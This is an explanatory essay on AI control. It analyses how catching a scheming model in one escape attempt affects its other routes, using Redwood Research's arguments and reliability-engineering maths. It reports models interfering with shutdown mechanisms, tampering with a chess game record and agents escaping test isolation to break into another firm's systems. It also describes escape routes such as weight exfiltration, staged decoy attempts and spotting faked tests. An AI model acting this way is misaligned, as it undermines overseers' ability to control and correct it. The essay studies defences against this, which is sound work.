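# How catching an AI in one escape attempt affects its other escape routes

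## Escape routes, parallel plans and what counts as a catch

AI control is a branch of AI safety research on how a developer can safely get useful work from an AI model even if the model is working against it. One outcome researchers want to prevent is an *escape*, a hard-to-reverse act by which an AI leaves its developer's control. For example, the AI might copy its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to an outside machine or take over the computers it runs on. Some researchers argue that escape attempts are not independent, so trying several at once may help an AI less than it seems to, even though only one has to work. A developer that catches one attempt can shut the model down, retrain it, monitor it more tightly and alert other organisations, and those steps may close escape routes the model has not yet used.

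### Ten routes at 10%

Suppose an AI has ten independent escape routes, each with a 10% chance of working. The chance that all ten fail is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one works is about 65%.

Multiplying the routes' separate failure chances is valid only if the routes are independent. The chance that two routes both fail is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails *given that the first has failed*. Using 0.9 for the second factor assumes that the first failure doesn't change the second route's chances. If the ten routes either all succeed or all fail, every factor after the first is 1, the product stays at 0.9, and the chance of at least one success is 10%, the same as with a single route.

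Reliability engineers use the same calculation for backup equipment. The handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, uses the term "parallel or redundant model" for a system that survives the loss of some of its components. A textbook from Open Oregon gives the example of a hospital in a storm, where the mains supply has a 40% chance of failing and two generators each have a 15% chance. The chance that all three fail is 0.4 × 0.15 × 0.15, or just under 1%, under the textbook's stated assumption that the failures are independent. The true risk is higher if both generators are in the same basement, where one flood could disable both.

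Course notes from Auburn University give a formula for cases between full independence and full dependence. It multiplies the parallel system's reliability, calculated as usual, by the chance that the one thing all the parts depend on is working. For the AI, this shared condition might be a single administrator's account that every route requires. The table keeps each route's overall chance at 10% and varies only how much of it depends on the shared condition.

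| Chance that the shared condition holds | Chance of each route if it holds | Chance that at least one of ten succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 65% |
| 50% | 20% | 45% |
| 20% | 50% | 20% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% |

Every row has the same expected number of successes, one, but the rows differ in how much the successes cluster. In the last row, nine cases out of ten bring no success, and the tenth brings ten, though one would have been enough. This tendency of routes to succeed or fail together is their *correlation*, and an estimate of the danger from many routes is of little use without it.

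### One model with several ways out

The claim that catching an AI in one escape attempt lowers its chances on other routes comes from *Catching AIs red-handed*, a post published in January 2024 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The post starts from the familiar worry that if safety measures fail even once, at a bad moment, the result may be irreversible. It points out that the model is in a similar position, because each attempt could expose it and its chances fall once it is found out.

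Suppose a company has developed a model and runs hundreds of copies of it to write code, review code and operate the company's computers. The model could escape in three ways. A copy that manages storage could send the weights to an outside machine, a copy that maintains the data centre could take control of it, and a third copy could start an unmonitored copy inside the company. Each of these separate ways to escape is a *route*. If the copies try all three over the same few days, and one success is enough, they are following a *parallel plan*.

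Escape is a narrower term than "loss of control", the phrase used in most policy documents. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) collects the definitions of that phrase. In the International AI Safety Report, it means AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a broader definition, which covers any loss of the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. People can also lose control over years as they stop exercising oversight, without any AI acting against them. An escape is a sudden loss of control that an AI actively causes. Redwood Research's post leaves out the slow kinds, including a model gradually sabotaging its work, and so does the argument about parallel routes.

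An AI is *scheming* when it appears to cooperate while secretly pursuing goals its developers do not want. Both the secrecy and the unwanted goal are required. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) uses the looser label "scheming-related" for cases with only one of the two. In the example, a copy is scheming if it reports the job finished but quietly carries on with the storage system for an end of its own. If it openly refused to stop work, it would be disobedient but not scheming, because it would not be hiding the refusal.

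### Three ways an attempt can end

An attempt can succeed. It can fail without anyone at the company learning what it was. Or someone can catch it.

An escape attempt can plausibly fail without anyone noticing. Redwood Research's post describes plans that need several copies of the model and fail because a later copy does not notice what an earlier one began, or notices but decides it is a bad time to act. A safeguard can also block a mildly suspicious action without referring it to a person to investigate. The post illustrates the possible outcomes with invented figures for a test in which a team plays the part of a scheming model against the company's defences. The company catches the model before release in 30% of cases and during use in another 60%. In 9.5% the model never escapes and is never caught, and in the remaining 0.5% it escapes.

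On a plain count of disasters, the 9.5% is as good as the 90%. For the model's other routes the two are quite different. After an unseen failure the company in the example knows on Wednesday what it knew on Monday, the model is still at work in every department, and the two routes it has not tried are as open as they were. An escape may tell the company a good deal, but too late to prevent it. Only a catch informs the defender in time. (An unseen failure can turn into a catch afterwards, if the company goes back over old records with better monitoring, which Redwood Research recommends.)

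The 65% figure is about right for routes that share no weakness, unless the company catches a failed attempt before the first success and acts on it.

### Why an odd event is not enough

A company that employs hundreds of copies of a model as programmers will see odd events every day: a missing file, a test nobody wrote, a security hole in new code. Nearly all will be mistakes. If each one set off an alarm that stopped work, the company would soon turn the alarm off. A *catch* therefore requires the company to observe the AI's actions in an attempt clearly enough to show that they were deliberate.

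In Redwood Research's example, one copy of the AI writes code with a subtle security flaw, a second copy reviews the code and leaves out only the tests that would have exposed the flaw, and a third tries to use the flaw to gain control of a machine. The flaw or the missing tests alone could be carelessness, but all three steps together are hard to read as anything except a plan.

Under the post's formal definition, a developer has caught its model when the developer can point to situations in which the model takes catastrophic actions far more often than it would if it were not looking for opportunities to take them. The developer can test this by putting the same model back into the same situation a hundred times, or by changing one detail and seeing what happens, which nobody can do with a human employee. Redwood Research still wants extreme confidence, and expects small inquiries to grow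 into a very large one, perhaps with the model switched off in the meantime. The definition also relies on defences good enough that no model can escape without at least some unmistakably deliberate acts, because a developer could not catch a model whose steps all looked innocent.

A harder case is a model that can be caught only through a pattern in its work. Over thousands of pieces of work, its choices lean towards insecure code, but no single choice proves anything. Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option*, a follow-up to the first post, distinguishes such patterns from single acts that investigation shows are clearly attacks, and treats the patterns as much more confusing to reason about. A company would presumably also be slower to act on a pattern.

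The record of claims about AI scheming gives good reason to demand evidence of intent, even when the stakes are this high. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares those claims with the attempts of the 1970s to teach apes language, which failed because they relied on striking anecdotes, lacked control conditions and didn't test more mundane explanations. One of its examples is a study of models playing chess against a strong program. The study counted some games as cheating when the model had only made an unexpected move, on the ground that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, though it might also have just played badly. In the same study, OpenAI's o3 model tried to rewrite the record of the board in 74% of its games, and Summerfield and colleagues think the charge of cheating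 is warranted in that case.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues' survey of posts on X shows how much sorting this takes in practice. It covered posts from October 2025 to March 2026 in which users shared screenshots or transcripts of AI systems misbehaving. A first, deliberately generous filter let through 183,420 posts. A language model then scored each post out of nine, with instructions to assume a mundane error when in doubt. Only 895 posts, fewer than one in 200, reached five, the score at which a scheming-related reading becomes more plausible than a mundane one. Removing duplicates left 698 incidents, of which 516 scored exactly five and none scored nine. Two human experts who scored a sample of 52 posts agreed substantially, though well short of completely. A developer has full logs and can rerun its model, so it should do better than someone judging from a screenshot, but it will still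 have to discard a great many false alarms to find one catch.

Clear proof that an act was deliberate doesn't establish its motive. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials in which thirteen language models worked on a simple task in a setting that contained a shutdown mechanism. Some models interfered with the mechanism up to 97% of the time, although the instructions explicitly told them not to. That rate is too high to be accidental. But it varied with how strong and clear the instruction was and where it appeared in the prompt, so the models may have been prioritizing one instruction over another rather than protecting a goal of their own.

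The same gap appeared outside the laboratory in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models escaped their isolation during security tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the most common reason the agents gave in their reasoning for joining the attack was to learn how their test was scored, and that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

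Redwood Research acknowledges that a model may do something clearly and intentionally bad without being a schemer, and that the other explanations are worrying too. Whether the model is a schemer matters less for its remaining escape routes than one might expect, because a company that has watched its model deliberately break into another firm's computers has enough reason to stop the model before anyone knows its motive.

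### Shared weaknesses and triggered responses

An AI's escape routes can be correlated before it tries any of them. If all three ways out of the company depend on the same administrator's account, closing that account closes all three. Engineers call the corresponding accident a *common-cause failure*. *NRC Follow-up Action* (Gutierrez, 2017) relays a definition on behalf of the US nuclear regulator: a loss of function in several parts from one shared root cause. Designers of power stations work to remove such causes. A defender facing an AI with many routes would welcome one, although every route that depends on the account stays open until the account is closed.

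The other source of correlation is the response that detection triggers. The storage system, the data centre and the unmonitored copy could each rest on a different flaw, but the same model is behind all three attempts. If the company catches the attempt on the storage system and switches the model off everywhere, the other two attempts end as well. This link does not exist until the catch. It can only lower the model's chances, and it cannot affect a route that has already succeeded. The dispute over safety in numbers is about this second link, because an AI that chose its routes carefully could avoid shared weaknesses, but every route would still depend on the AI itself.

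Whether catching one escape attempt does enough to block the others to matter depends on facts about the company and its staff, including how fast they respond. The response time runs from the first detection until the other routes are closed. It includes the time people need to understand what they have detected, which is longer because the standard for a catch is high. A company can shorten the response time by pausing the model on suspicion and investigating afterwards.

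Withdrawing a caught model from customers does little if copies keep working inside the company, or if a related model with the same tendencies takes over the work. Redwood Research's follow-up post therefore proposes a broad minimum response for a reasonable company. When it first finds that a model in use is scheming, the company should say so publicly and stop virtually all use of every model of similar or greater capability. It should bring one back only if independent AI safety experts with no conflicts of interest believe that doing so is the company's best way to reduce risk.

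The developer may not respond at all. Redwood Research's first post predicted that many people with a stake in the model would oppose a shutdown when the moment came, and that customers would likely want contracts penalising the company whenever the model is unavailable. It therefore urged developers to commit in advance. The follow-up is more pessimistic. Its author thinks that companies with strong evidence of escape attempts won't necessarily stop using the model, sometimes for a defensible reason, such as needing it to reduce the danger from other developers' AIs, and sometimes without one. He guesses that companies that keep using a model they know to be scheming will fall short of even that minimum.

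## The argument that one catch lowers the chances of every later attempt

Redwood Research's argument that a catch lowers a model's later chances has five premises:

1. To escape, the model must do at least a few things that are clearly deliberate.
2. When it does them, the developer has a good chance of catching it before it succeeds.
3. From a catch, the developer learns that this model is working against it and gets an example of how.
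4. The developer acts on what it has learned, by switching the model off or by improving its defences.
5. The same model is behind the later attempts, so whatever the developer does about the model affects them too.

If all five hold, a later attempt is less likely to succeed than it would have been if nobody had noticed the earlier one.

The last premise depends on a difference between AIs and human staff. Buck Shlegeris, who wrote Redwood Research's follow-up post, explained it in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Probably fewer than 1% of Google's employees are spies, so if a spy takes a sensitive action, the employee who reviews it probably isn't a spy too. With copies of one AI, probably either all are scheming or none are. This is normally bad for the developer, because the copy that reviews code may be scheming along with the copy that wrote it. But it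 also means that catching one copy gives the developer some evidence about every other copy, whereas catching one human spy reveals little about other employees.

Redwood Research concludes that people who design and test safety measures should try to ensure that a scheming model doesn't cause a catastrophe before someone catches it, and should count a catch as a success. It adds that a single catch doesn't make the developer safe on its own. How much safer the developer becomes depends on what it does next.

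### Which routes each response closes

Suppose the company in the earlier example catches the copy that was trying to send the weights out of the storage system. The data centre and the unmonitored copy are still possible ways out.

Stopping the model closes every route that needs the model to do anything more, including routes nobody at the company has thought of. It doesn't recover weights that have already left the company or stop an unmonitored copy that is already running where the company can't shut it down. The next model may also be no better. In Redwood Research's follow-up post, Shlegeris imagines a company that looks for the cause of the misbehaviour without a very principled method, then trains a new model with a fix and deploys it. He suggests that a reasonable observer might then put the chance that the new model is scheming at about 60%. The company could test the new model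 by putting it in the place of one of the original copies in the old attempt and seeing whether it goes along. Redwood Research warns that the new model must not have come across the attempt in its training data.

A stop may also be only partial. Shlegeris uses "stop deploying" to mean going back to a small group of users who know that the model can't be trusted. That allows further study of the model, but it leaves any escape routes that are open from inside that group.

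If retraining removed the model's tendency to attempt escapes, it could close just as many routes and still leave the company with a working model. But if it only taught the model to avoid the kind of attempt the company had caught, the data centre would be as exposed as before. Neither kind of retraining would change a copy that had already got out.

Shlegeris explains why it is hard to predict which result the company will get. A schemer that behaves well in training earns the same rewards as an honest model, so ordinary training gives it no particular push away from its hidden goals. That worry would mostly go away if training penalised scheming in a huge number of examples. A handful of caught attempts falls in between, because the push they give is small compared with all the training the model has already had. He thinks predictions have to come from experiments, since the basic theory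 of training doesn't give an answer.

Retraining also has drawbacks for the defender. Redwood Research points out that the model might learn from the training examples which countermeasures the company uses and which approaches fail. The retrained model may also stop repeating the attempt in the same situation, even if it attempts escapes just as often overall, and the company then loses a useful example to study.

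Tighter monitoring leaves the other routes open but gives the company a better chance of catching the model on them. The company can see which safeguards worked, repair any weakness the model exposed, and use the attempt to improve its automated detectors. Shlegeris mentions preliminary experiments in which detectors trained on examples from elsewhere improved substantially with one example from the model itself. The improvement should be largest for attempts that resemble the one the company caught and that pass through systems it watches. Attempts that do neither may be no harder than before.

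Better detectors also make it worth rechecking old records. The copy in the data centre may have begun preparing last week, or tried something in the spring that failed unnoticed. To limit the work, Redwood Research suggests rechecking only the most suspicious tenth of past actions, as ranked by a weaker model that the company trusts. If the company keeps catching attempts, it can recheck less and less often, so that the number of rechecks grows only with the logarithm of the number of catches. Rechecking can't recover anything the company didn't record. It can't undo an escape either, but it may reveal one.

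Of these responses, only warning others reaches beyond the company. A firm that rents out computers could look for an escaped copy, and another developer could suspend a similar model. According to Redwood Research, a catch on a similar model can justify a shutdown and serve as public evidence, but most methods for improving defences need a catch on the very model in use. Redwood Research also thinks that clear evidence of this kind could make international cooperation or strong domestic policy more likely. Either would presumably take far longer than an escape attempt, and neither would close the two routes left inside the company.

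A visible catch might make other AIs more likely to attempt an escape, even as it makes those attempts less likely to work. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Joe Carlsmith considers several AIs that seek power at about the same time without coordinating. If people catch and correct one of them, the others may find their own position getting worse, which could give them a reason to act now. He adds that timing matters a great deal, because people have time to regain full control between attempts six months apart but may not between attempts a few days apart.

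### A hundred attempts, one after another

Redwood Research uses invented numbers to show how much a company's response to catching an escape attempt matters. Suppose the company catches 99% of attempts and the other 1% succeed. If it changes nothing after each catch, the chance that the model fails 100 times in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance that it escapes within 100 attempts is about 63%.

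If each catch halves the model's chance on its next attempt, the chances are 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, and the total chance of escape stays below 2% however many times the model tries. The table also includes a weaker case, in which each catch reduces the next chance by only a tenth.

| Number of attempts | Chance of escape if nothing changes | If each catch cuts the next chance by a tenth | If each catch halves the next chance |
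|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.3% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 2.0% |

If the first attempt has a small chance *p* of succeeding and each catch multiplies the next chance by *r*, the total chance of escape over a long series is close to *p*/(1 − *r*). Even a modest improvement after each catch limits this total, which would otherwise approach certainty as attempts continue. But the total can never be lower than *p*, because what the company learns from a catch can't affect the first attempt. In the halving case, the first attempt accounts for half of the 2%. This is a good reason to concentrate on the period before the first catch, as Redwood Research recommends.

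The sums assume the company catches every failed attempt. If it caught only half of them, and halved the next attempt's chance of success only after those, the total would be about 4%. The sums also assume the company finishes responding to one attempt before the next begins, which isn't true when a model pursues several routes at once.

The model has some control over how often it tries to escape, and one that tries often is likely to give itself away early. Redwood Research imagines a model that makes more than 1,000 attempts and can't tell the start of its deployment from the end. If the company carefully oversees just the first 0.25% of the model's work, it has about a 92% chance of seeing at least one attempt, though its staff might not recognise it. A model that makes few attempts avoids this risk but has fewer chances to succeed.

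### When bad news lowers the estimated risk

In Redwood Research's second example, which also uses invented numbers, the company's estimate of the danger goes down after a catch, even though the catch proves that the company's fears were justified.

Before training the model, the company thinks there is a 25% chance that it will be a schemer. It also thinks that a schemer would have a 10% chance of escaping at some point, either before or after a catch. The estimated risk of an escape by a scheming model is therefore 25% × 10%, or 2.5%. Then the company catches the model in an attempt, and the 25% becomes 100%. But the investigation finds that several lines of defence had each independently prevented the escape, and the people who tested those defences don't seem to have overlooked any obvious strategies. The company also uses the attempt to strengthen its defences. It now puts the chance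 that this schemer ever escapes at 2%. Because the model is certain to be a schemer, the estimated risk is also 2%, down from 2.5%.

The rise from 25% to 100% is a change in what the company knows, since the model was a schemer before anyone caught it. The fall from 10% to 2% does bear on the model's other routes, but part of it also comes from the company learning that its old defences were better than it feared.

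The estimate goes down only because a schemer's chance of escape falls far enough. With an initial suspicion of 25%, that chance has to drop to a quarter of its old value just to keep the total risk unchanged. A company that began with a 10% suspicion would have estimated the risk at 1%, and the same catch and improvements would double that estimate to 2%. The less a company suspected its model beforehand, the less likely a catch is to lower its risk estimate.

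Redwood Research calls its story optimistic. If the investigation had found that the escape came far too close to succeeding, the company in the story could have confidently concluded that it needed to shut the model down.

### One critical try for each side

The arithmetic bears on an old worry in AI safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's earliest writers, holds that people have to get AI alignment right on the "first critical try". In the passage that Carlsmith quotes, he accepts that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems. But once an AI can kill everyone, he says, people can't learn from a sufficiently bad mistake, because nobody will be left to correct it.

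In May 2026 Yudkowsky restated the point in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, with examples from engineering and war. One example is the Maginot Line, the border forts that France began building eleven years before Germany attacked in 1940. France had learned a great deal from the First World War and could learn from each battle, but it could not go back and extend the line once the Germans had come through the Ardennes and taken the country.

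Redwood Research applies the same idea to the model, so that both sides badly need to succeed on their first critical try.

Commenters on Yudkowsky's post discussed the same idea. One asked whether the curse also applies to an AI that attempts a takeover, in which case its first attempt would probably fail. Another replied that both sides in a war have only one chance, and that winning just requires making fewer mistakes than the enemy. This second commenter was also very sceptical that a failed takeover would lead to lasting protection against later ones.

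That last doubt seems right to me as a description of what could happen by default, and it shows that the symmetry is imperfect.

An AI takeover would be a permanent failure for humans, whatever anyone decided afterwards. A failed escape attempt stops an AI permanently only if people act to make it so, and a model loses very little if its developer catches it and then carries on as before.

The developer must also still be able to respond after the attempt. Yudkowsky describes the Viking 1 Mars lander, which engineers designed to accept software updates by radio so that they could fix problems after launch. In 1982 an update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and no later update could get through. A company could similarly lose its ability to respond if its monitoring or its off switch runs on computers the model helps to operate.

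### Keeping a caught model in use

Shlegeris examines the case in which the developer keeps using the model and a catch is useful only as an example to learn from. The chance of staying safe is then the chance of catching an attempt before a disaster when the developer has no examples, multiplied by the same chance when it has one example, and so on. This product depends on how quickly its factors approach 1.

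He thinks they rise quickly. He suspects that if the company kept using the AI with mostly the same safeguards, and made full use of every attempt it caught, it would add only about 1 to 5 times the risk it had already run before the first catch. In the simple series above, if the company catches the first attempt, an added risk equal to the original means that each catch halves the next attempt's chance of success, and an added risk of five times the original means that each catch cuts that chance by about a sixth.

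He also guesses that after 10 to 1,000 caught attempts a company would probably have enough data to mostly resolve the risk, by training the model not to make such attempts or by some more sophisticated method. At a constant 1% chance of success per attempt, a model would have about a 10% chance of escaping within ten attempts and would be almost certain to escape within 1,000. A company could therefore tolerate needing 1,000 examples only if other measures cut the risk long before the retraining worked, or if most of the examples were variations it had produced safely from a few real attempts. Shlegeris expects such variations to reduce the number of real attempts needed.

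Both ranges are one researcher's judgments. He considers using a known schemer highly risky and justified only in desperate circumstances, and he does not present the ranges as an argument for continuing to use one.

### Staged attempts and narrow fixes

A scheming model might deliberately make a few clumsy attempts so that its developer feels safe or guards the wrong places. Redwood Research concedes that it is hard to be confident an attempt was real. But it replies that a model that wants to cause a catastrophe must eventually make a serious attempt, so the developer should keep testing whether it would catch the first one, however many weak attempts it has already stopped. Redwood Research thinks that staging weak attempts is very unlikely to be a good strategy against a developer that takes this possibility into account.

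The reply is much stronger if the developer stops using the model after any catch, because a staged attempt is still deliberate and would have the same result as a real one. If the developer keeps using it, the model loses less by staging attempts, and a long record of easy catches is weak evidence that the next attempt will be easy to catch too.

A company can also draw too narrow a lesson from a catch, even if the model does nothing to mislead it. It may repair the exact weakness behind the attempt on the storage system and leave the data centre no better protected. In machine learning, this is called overfitting, where a system learns the peculiarities of its examples and misses the general pattern. To avoid this, Redwood Research proposes turning one caught attempt into many different ones, which it calls proliferation. Investigators can let the attempt continue in a simulation to see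 where it was heading, or change the situation slightly and see whether copies of the model try something else. Redwood Research expects a serious attempt to involve more than five actions, often by several copies with different information, so investigators should have many details to vary.

The model could avoid being caught in these altered situations by recognising them as fakes and behaving innocently, but Redwood Research thinks it would struggle to do so while still joining in real attempts that look almost the same. This reply seems good for routes similar to the one the model was caught using. For a route that shares nothing with that one except the model, the company still needs defences that don't depend on past examples, and Redwood Research advises against ever completely stopping the tests of those defences.

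### A model that learns about the catch

If the model finds out that its developer has caught it, its next attempt may be harder to catch. Shlegeris worries that a model retrained on the caught attempt might be able to reason about having been caught when it is in other situations, and might become sneakier or switch to a different setting. It might also become more brazen, attacking more often and deliberately doing worse work. He therefore leans towards training a separate detector on the caught attempt and leaving the model unchanged.

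This puts the responses in conflict. Retraining the model may reveal to it that it was caught, and a public warning could do the same if the model can read the news or if the company later trains it on recent text. Keeping the catch secret would preserve the value of the example, but would leave other organisations without a warning. Stopping the model avoids most of the problem, because a model that isn't running can't use what it learns.

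A developer may have reason to deliberately tell the model that it was caught. Shlegeris suggests that evidence of a real attempt could convince the model that the developer knows it is scheming, which might make it more willing to strike a deal.

### Systems whose actions people cannot interpret

Redwood Research acknowledges that most of its methods need people to have some understanding of what the AI is doing, so they won't work for vastly superhuman AIs. If nobody can follow the model's actions, investigators can't tell a good variation of an attempt from a meaningless one, or judge how close the attempt came to success. They may not even be able to recognise the attempt as deliberate, in which case there is no catch to respond to. Of the four responses, stopping the model requires the least understanding, but someone still has to see a reason to do it in time.

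The harder disagreement is over whether catching models like today's would help with much more capable ones. Yudkowsky compares the problem to deciding whom to trust with a billion dollars by watching how they handle ten dollars. The same person can work out when stealing is worthwhile. An AI that can't yet take over may likewise behave well for reasons that no longer apply once it can.

In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, Sam Marks accepts that there will be critical tries but expects work on weaker AIs to improve the odds substantially. He thinks the benefit depends on how much time people have with the weaker systems, how well they use it, and how closely those systems resemble the stronger ones in relevant ways. As other participants noted, the two sides disagree about quantities, and neither gives figures for them.

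## A model of when the response outruns parallel routes

In a parallel plan, the routes are already under way together when the company detects the first one, unlike the attempts in Redwood Research's series of a hundred. How many of the other routes the company can still stop depends on how long it takes to respond (the *response delay*) and what share of the remaining routes its response closes (the *reach*).

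### Common causes in engineering

Safety assessments of nuclear power plants have found that redundant systems are unavailable mainly because of common-cause failures. To find these failures, analysts look for whatever the parts share, such as a design, a maintenance routine or a damp room.

The simplest calculation is the beta-factor model. It splits each part's chance of failing, *Q*, into a share β that comes from causes hitting all the parts together and a share 1 − β that comes from causes peculiar to that part. For two parts, the chance that both fail is very nearly

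P(both fail) = βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

Suppose two pumps each fail to start one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together one time in 10,000. If a tenth of each pump's failures have a common cause, the probability that both fail from that cause is 0.001, and the probability that both fail independently is 0.000081. Both pumps then fail together about one time in 925, which is about eleven times as often as if all failures were independent, and almost all of that risk comes from the common cause.

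β is a fixed share with no time in it, so it can't distinguish a response that takes an hour from one that takes a month. Marshall and Olkin (1966), in *A Multivariate Exponential Distribution*, described common causes as events that happen at particular moments. In their "fatal shock" model, shocks arrive at random but at steady average rates. Shocks that destroy only the first part arrive at rate μ₁, shocks that destroy only the second at rate μ₂, and shocks that destroy both at rate μ₁₂. The chance that the first part lasts beyond time *s* and the second beyond time *t* is

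P(X > s, Y > t) = exp[−μ₁s − μ₂t − μ₁₂·max(s, t)]

The last term contains the later of the two times because a shared shock before then would destroy a part that still has to be working. The correlation between the two lifetimes is μ₁₂/(μ₁ + μ₂ + μ₁₂).

Suppose each of two generators suffers its own fatal shocks at a rate of 0.09 a year, and shared shocks destroy both at a rate of 0.01 a year. A tenth of each generator's failures are again shared. The correlation is only about 5%, but the chance of losing both within a year is 1.7%, compared with 0.9% for independent generators with the same individual reliability.

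Marshall and Olkin show that if each part's own reliability stays the same, shared shocks always help a system that needs both parts and harm a system that needs only one. An AI with a parallel plan needs only one route to succeed, so shared shocks lower its chances below the 65% calculated for ten independent routes.

### When the first detection sets off the shock

In the standard theory, shocks come from outside the system, so nothing that happens to one part makes a shared shock more likely. *Exogenous shock models* (2018) gives the general construction, in which a system of *d* parts has 2^*d* − 1 independent shocks, one for every possible group of parts.

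The shared shock to an AI's escape routes is the company's response, which can't come until the company detects one of the routes. Marshall and Olkin's closest example is a jet engine that explodes and instantly destroys the engine next to it. A company's response, by contrast, takes time and may not reach every route.

This timing model is an original illustration with invented rates. An AI pursues *n* identical routes at the same time. On each route, it succeeds at rate λ and the company detects it at rate δ. Detection closes that route immediately. The other routes stay open for the response delay *R*, after which the company closes them all. The AI escapes if any route succeeds before it is closed. With λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.09 a day, an open route has roughly a 1% chance of succeeding and a 9% chance of being detected over the next day.

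The chance of escape follows in four steps.

1. On a single route, success and detection are in a race. The textbook chapter *Exponential Distributions* gives the rule for races of this kind: the rates add up to the rate at which somebody wins, and each contestant wins in proportion to its own rate. One route therefore ends after ten days on average, and it ends in success with probability λ/(λ + δ), or 10%.
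2. With *n* routes, successes arrive at a total rate of *n*λ and detections at a total rate of *n*δ. The chance that a detection comes first is *n*δ/(*n*λ + *n*δ), which simplifies to δ/(λ + δ), or 90%.
3. After that detection, *n* − 1 routes are still open. Because the rates are constant, it makes no difference how long the routes have already been running. Each of them succeeds before the response arrives with probability *q*, where q = [λ/(λ + δ)]·(1 − e^(−(λ + δ)R)).
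4. The AI fails only if a detection comes first and none of the remaining routes then succeeds in time.

The result is

P(escape) = 1 − [δ/(λ + δ)]·(1 − q)^(n − 1)

| Response delay | Chance of escape, ten routes | Chance of escape, a hundred routes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| 1 hour | 10% | 14% |
| 1 day | 17% | 65% |
| 7 days | 43% | 99% |
| 30 days | 63% | over 99% |
| No shared response | 65% | over 99% |

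With an instant response, ten routes give the AI no better chance of escape than one. The chance rises to 65% if there is no shared response, the same as for independent routes. A response that takes a month is hardly better than none, because by then about 95% of the remaining routes would have succeeded or failed anyway.

The early days of delay add the most risk. At first, each day adds about eight percentage points to the ten-route figure, because nine routes are still running and each has about a 1% chance of success per day. To keep the added risk below one point, the company would have to respond within about three hours.

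### Why the number of routes cancels out

When the response is instant, a hundred routes are no better for the AI than one, because each extra route is also an extra chance of being noticed. The first success or detection comes after ten days on average with one route, one day with ten routes, and about two and a half hours with a hundred. Successes and detections become more frequent by the same factor, so a detection still comes first nine times out of ten.

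This result depends on the AI's own attempts triggering the response. Suppose instead that the company detected nothing, but an event independent of the attempts closed every route at a rate of 0.09 a day. For example, the company might replace the AI with an unrelated one on an unpredictable date. An AI with one route would again have a 10% chance of escape. With ten routes, successes would arrive at a total rate of 0.1 a day while the closing event still arrived at 0.09, so the chance of escape would be about 53%. An ordinary Marshall–Olkin shock works this way, so the AI keeps much of the benefit of having several routes.

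The cancellation is exact only when the delay is zero, and the more routes there are, the less delay the company can tolerate. In the table, the chance of escape is 65% both for a hundred routes with a one-day response and for ten routes with no shared response. A company that tests its response against two or three routes may therefore conclude that it is fast enough when it is too slow for a plan with many more.

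### Partial reach

Suppose that the company responds instantly but has only an 80% chance of closing each remaining route. Each of the nine other routes then has a 20% chance of staying open and, if open, a 10% chance of succeeding, or 2% overall. The chance of escape is 1 − 0.9 × 0.98^9, or 25%. This is two and a half times the chance when an instant response closes every remaining route.

The 25% chance of escape applies if the routes the company missed stay open until they succeed or the company detects them one by one. If the company instead followed every later detection with another response with the same 80% reach, the chance would fall to about 19%. Treating the incident as over after the first response therefore leaves the chance of escape about six percentage points higher.

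Marshall and Olkin also considered shocks that reach both parts but don't always destroy both. A shared shock that destroys only one part has the same effect as a shock aimed at that part alone. Similarly, a company-wide response that closes only one route adds nothing to the correlation between routes. Announcing a company-wide response is therefore no evidence that it closes more than one route.

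Delay and reach fit into one formula. If *c* is the reach, the chance that a remaining route succeeds becomes

q = [λ/(λ + δ)]·(1 − c·e^(−(λ + δ)R))

The term e^(−(λ + δ)R) is the chance that a route is still undecided when the response arrives. A response can stop a route only if the route is still undecided and the response reaches it, so the two chances multiply. The table shows the results for ten routes.

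| Response delay | Reach 100% | Reach 80% | Reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 25% | 43% |
| 1 hour | 10% | 25% | 43% |
| 1 day | 17% | 30% | 46% |
| 7 days | 43% | 49% | 55% |
| 30 days | 63% | 64% | 64% |

### Speed or reach

Whether speed or reach matters more depends on which is worse to begin with. A company that takes a week to respond and reaches 80% of the routes leaves a 49% chance of escape. Perfect reach would lower that only to 43%, while an instant response would lower it to 25%. For a company that responds within an hour and also reaches 80% of the routes, removing the last hour of delay would lower the chance of escape by only a fifth of a percentage point. Closing the routes it misses would lower the chance from 25% to 10%.

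The formula also lets us compare missed routes with delays. With these numbers, missing a fifth of the routes does as much harm as a delay of about 2.2 days, and an hour's delay does as much harm as missing 0.4% of the routes. Once a company can respond within hours, it gains more from finding overlooked routes than from responding faster.

That conclusion applies to routes that take about ten days. The formula depends only on the ratio of the delay to this time, so if the routes took ten hours on average, every "day" in the tables would become an "hour". A one-hour response would then leave a 17% chance of escape, and a one-day response would leave 62%. Against an AI that works this quickly, speed again matters most, and a response that waits for a meeting may be too late whatever its reach.

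Research on computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, supports both halves of this. In 2001 the Code-Red worm infected almost 360,000 computers in fourteen hours. Two years later, *Internet Quarantine*, by Moore, Shannon and colleagues, simulated how quickly and widely defenders would have to act to contain such a worm. The paper counted a worm as contained if it infected no more than 1% of the vulnerable machines within 24 hours.

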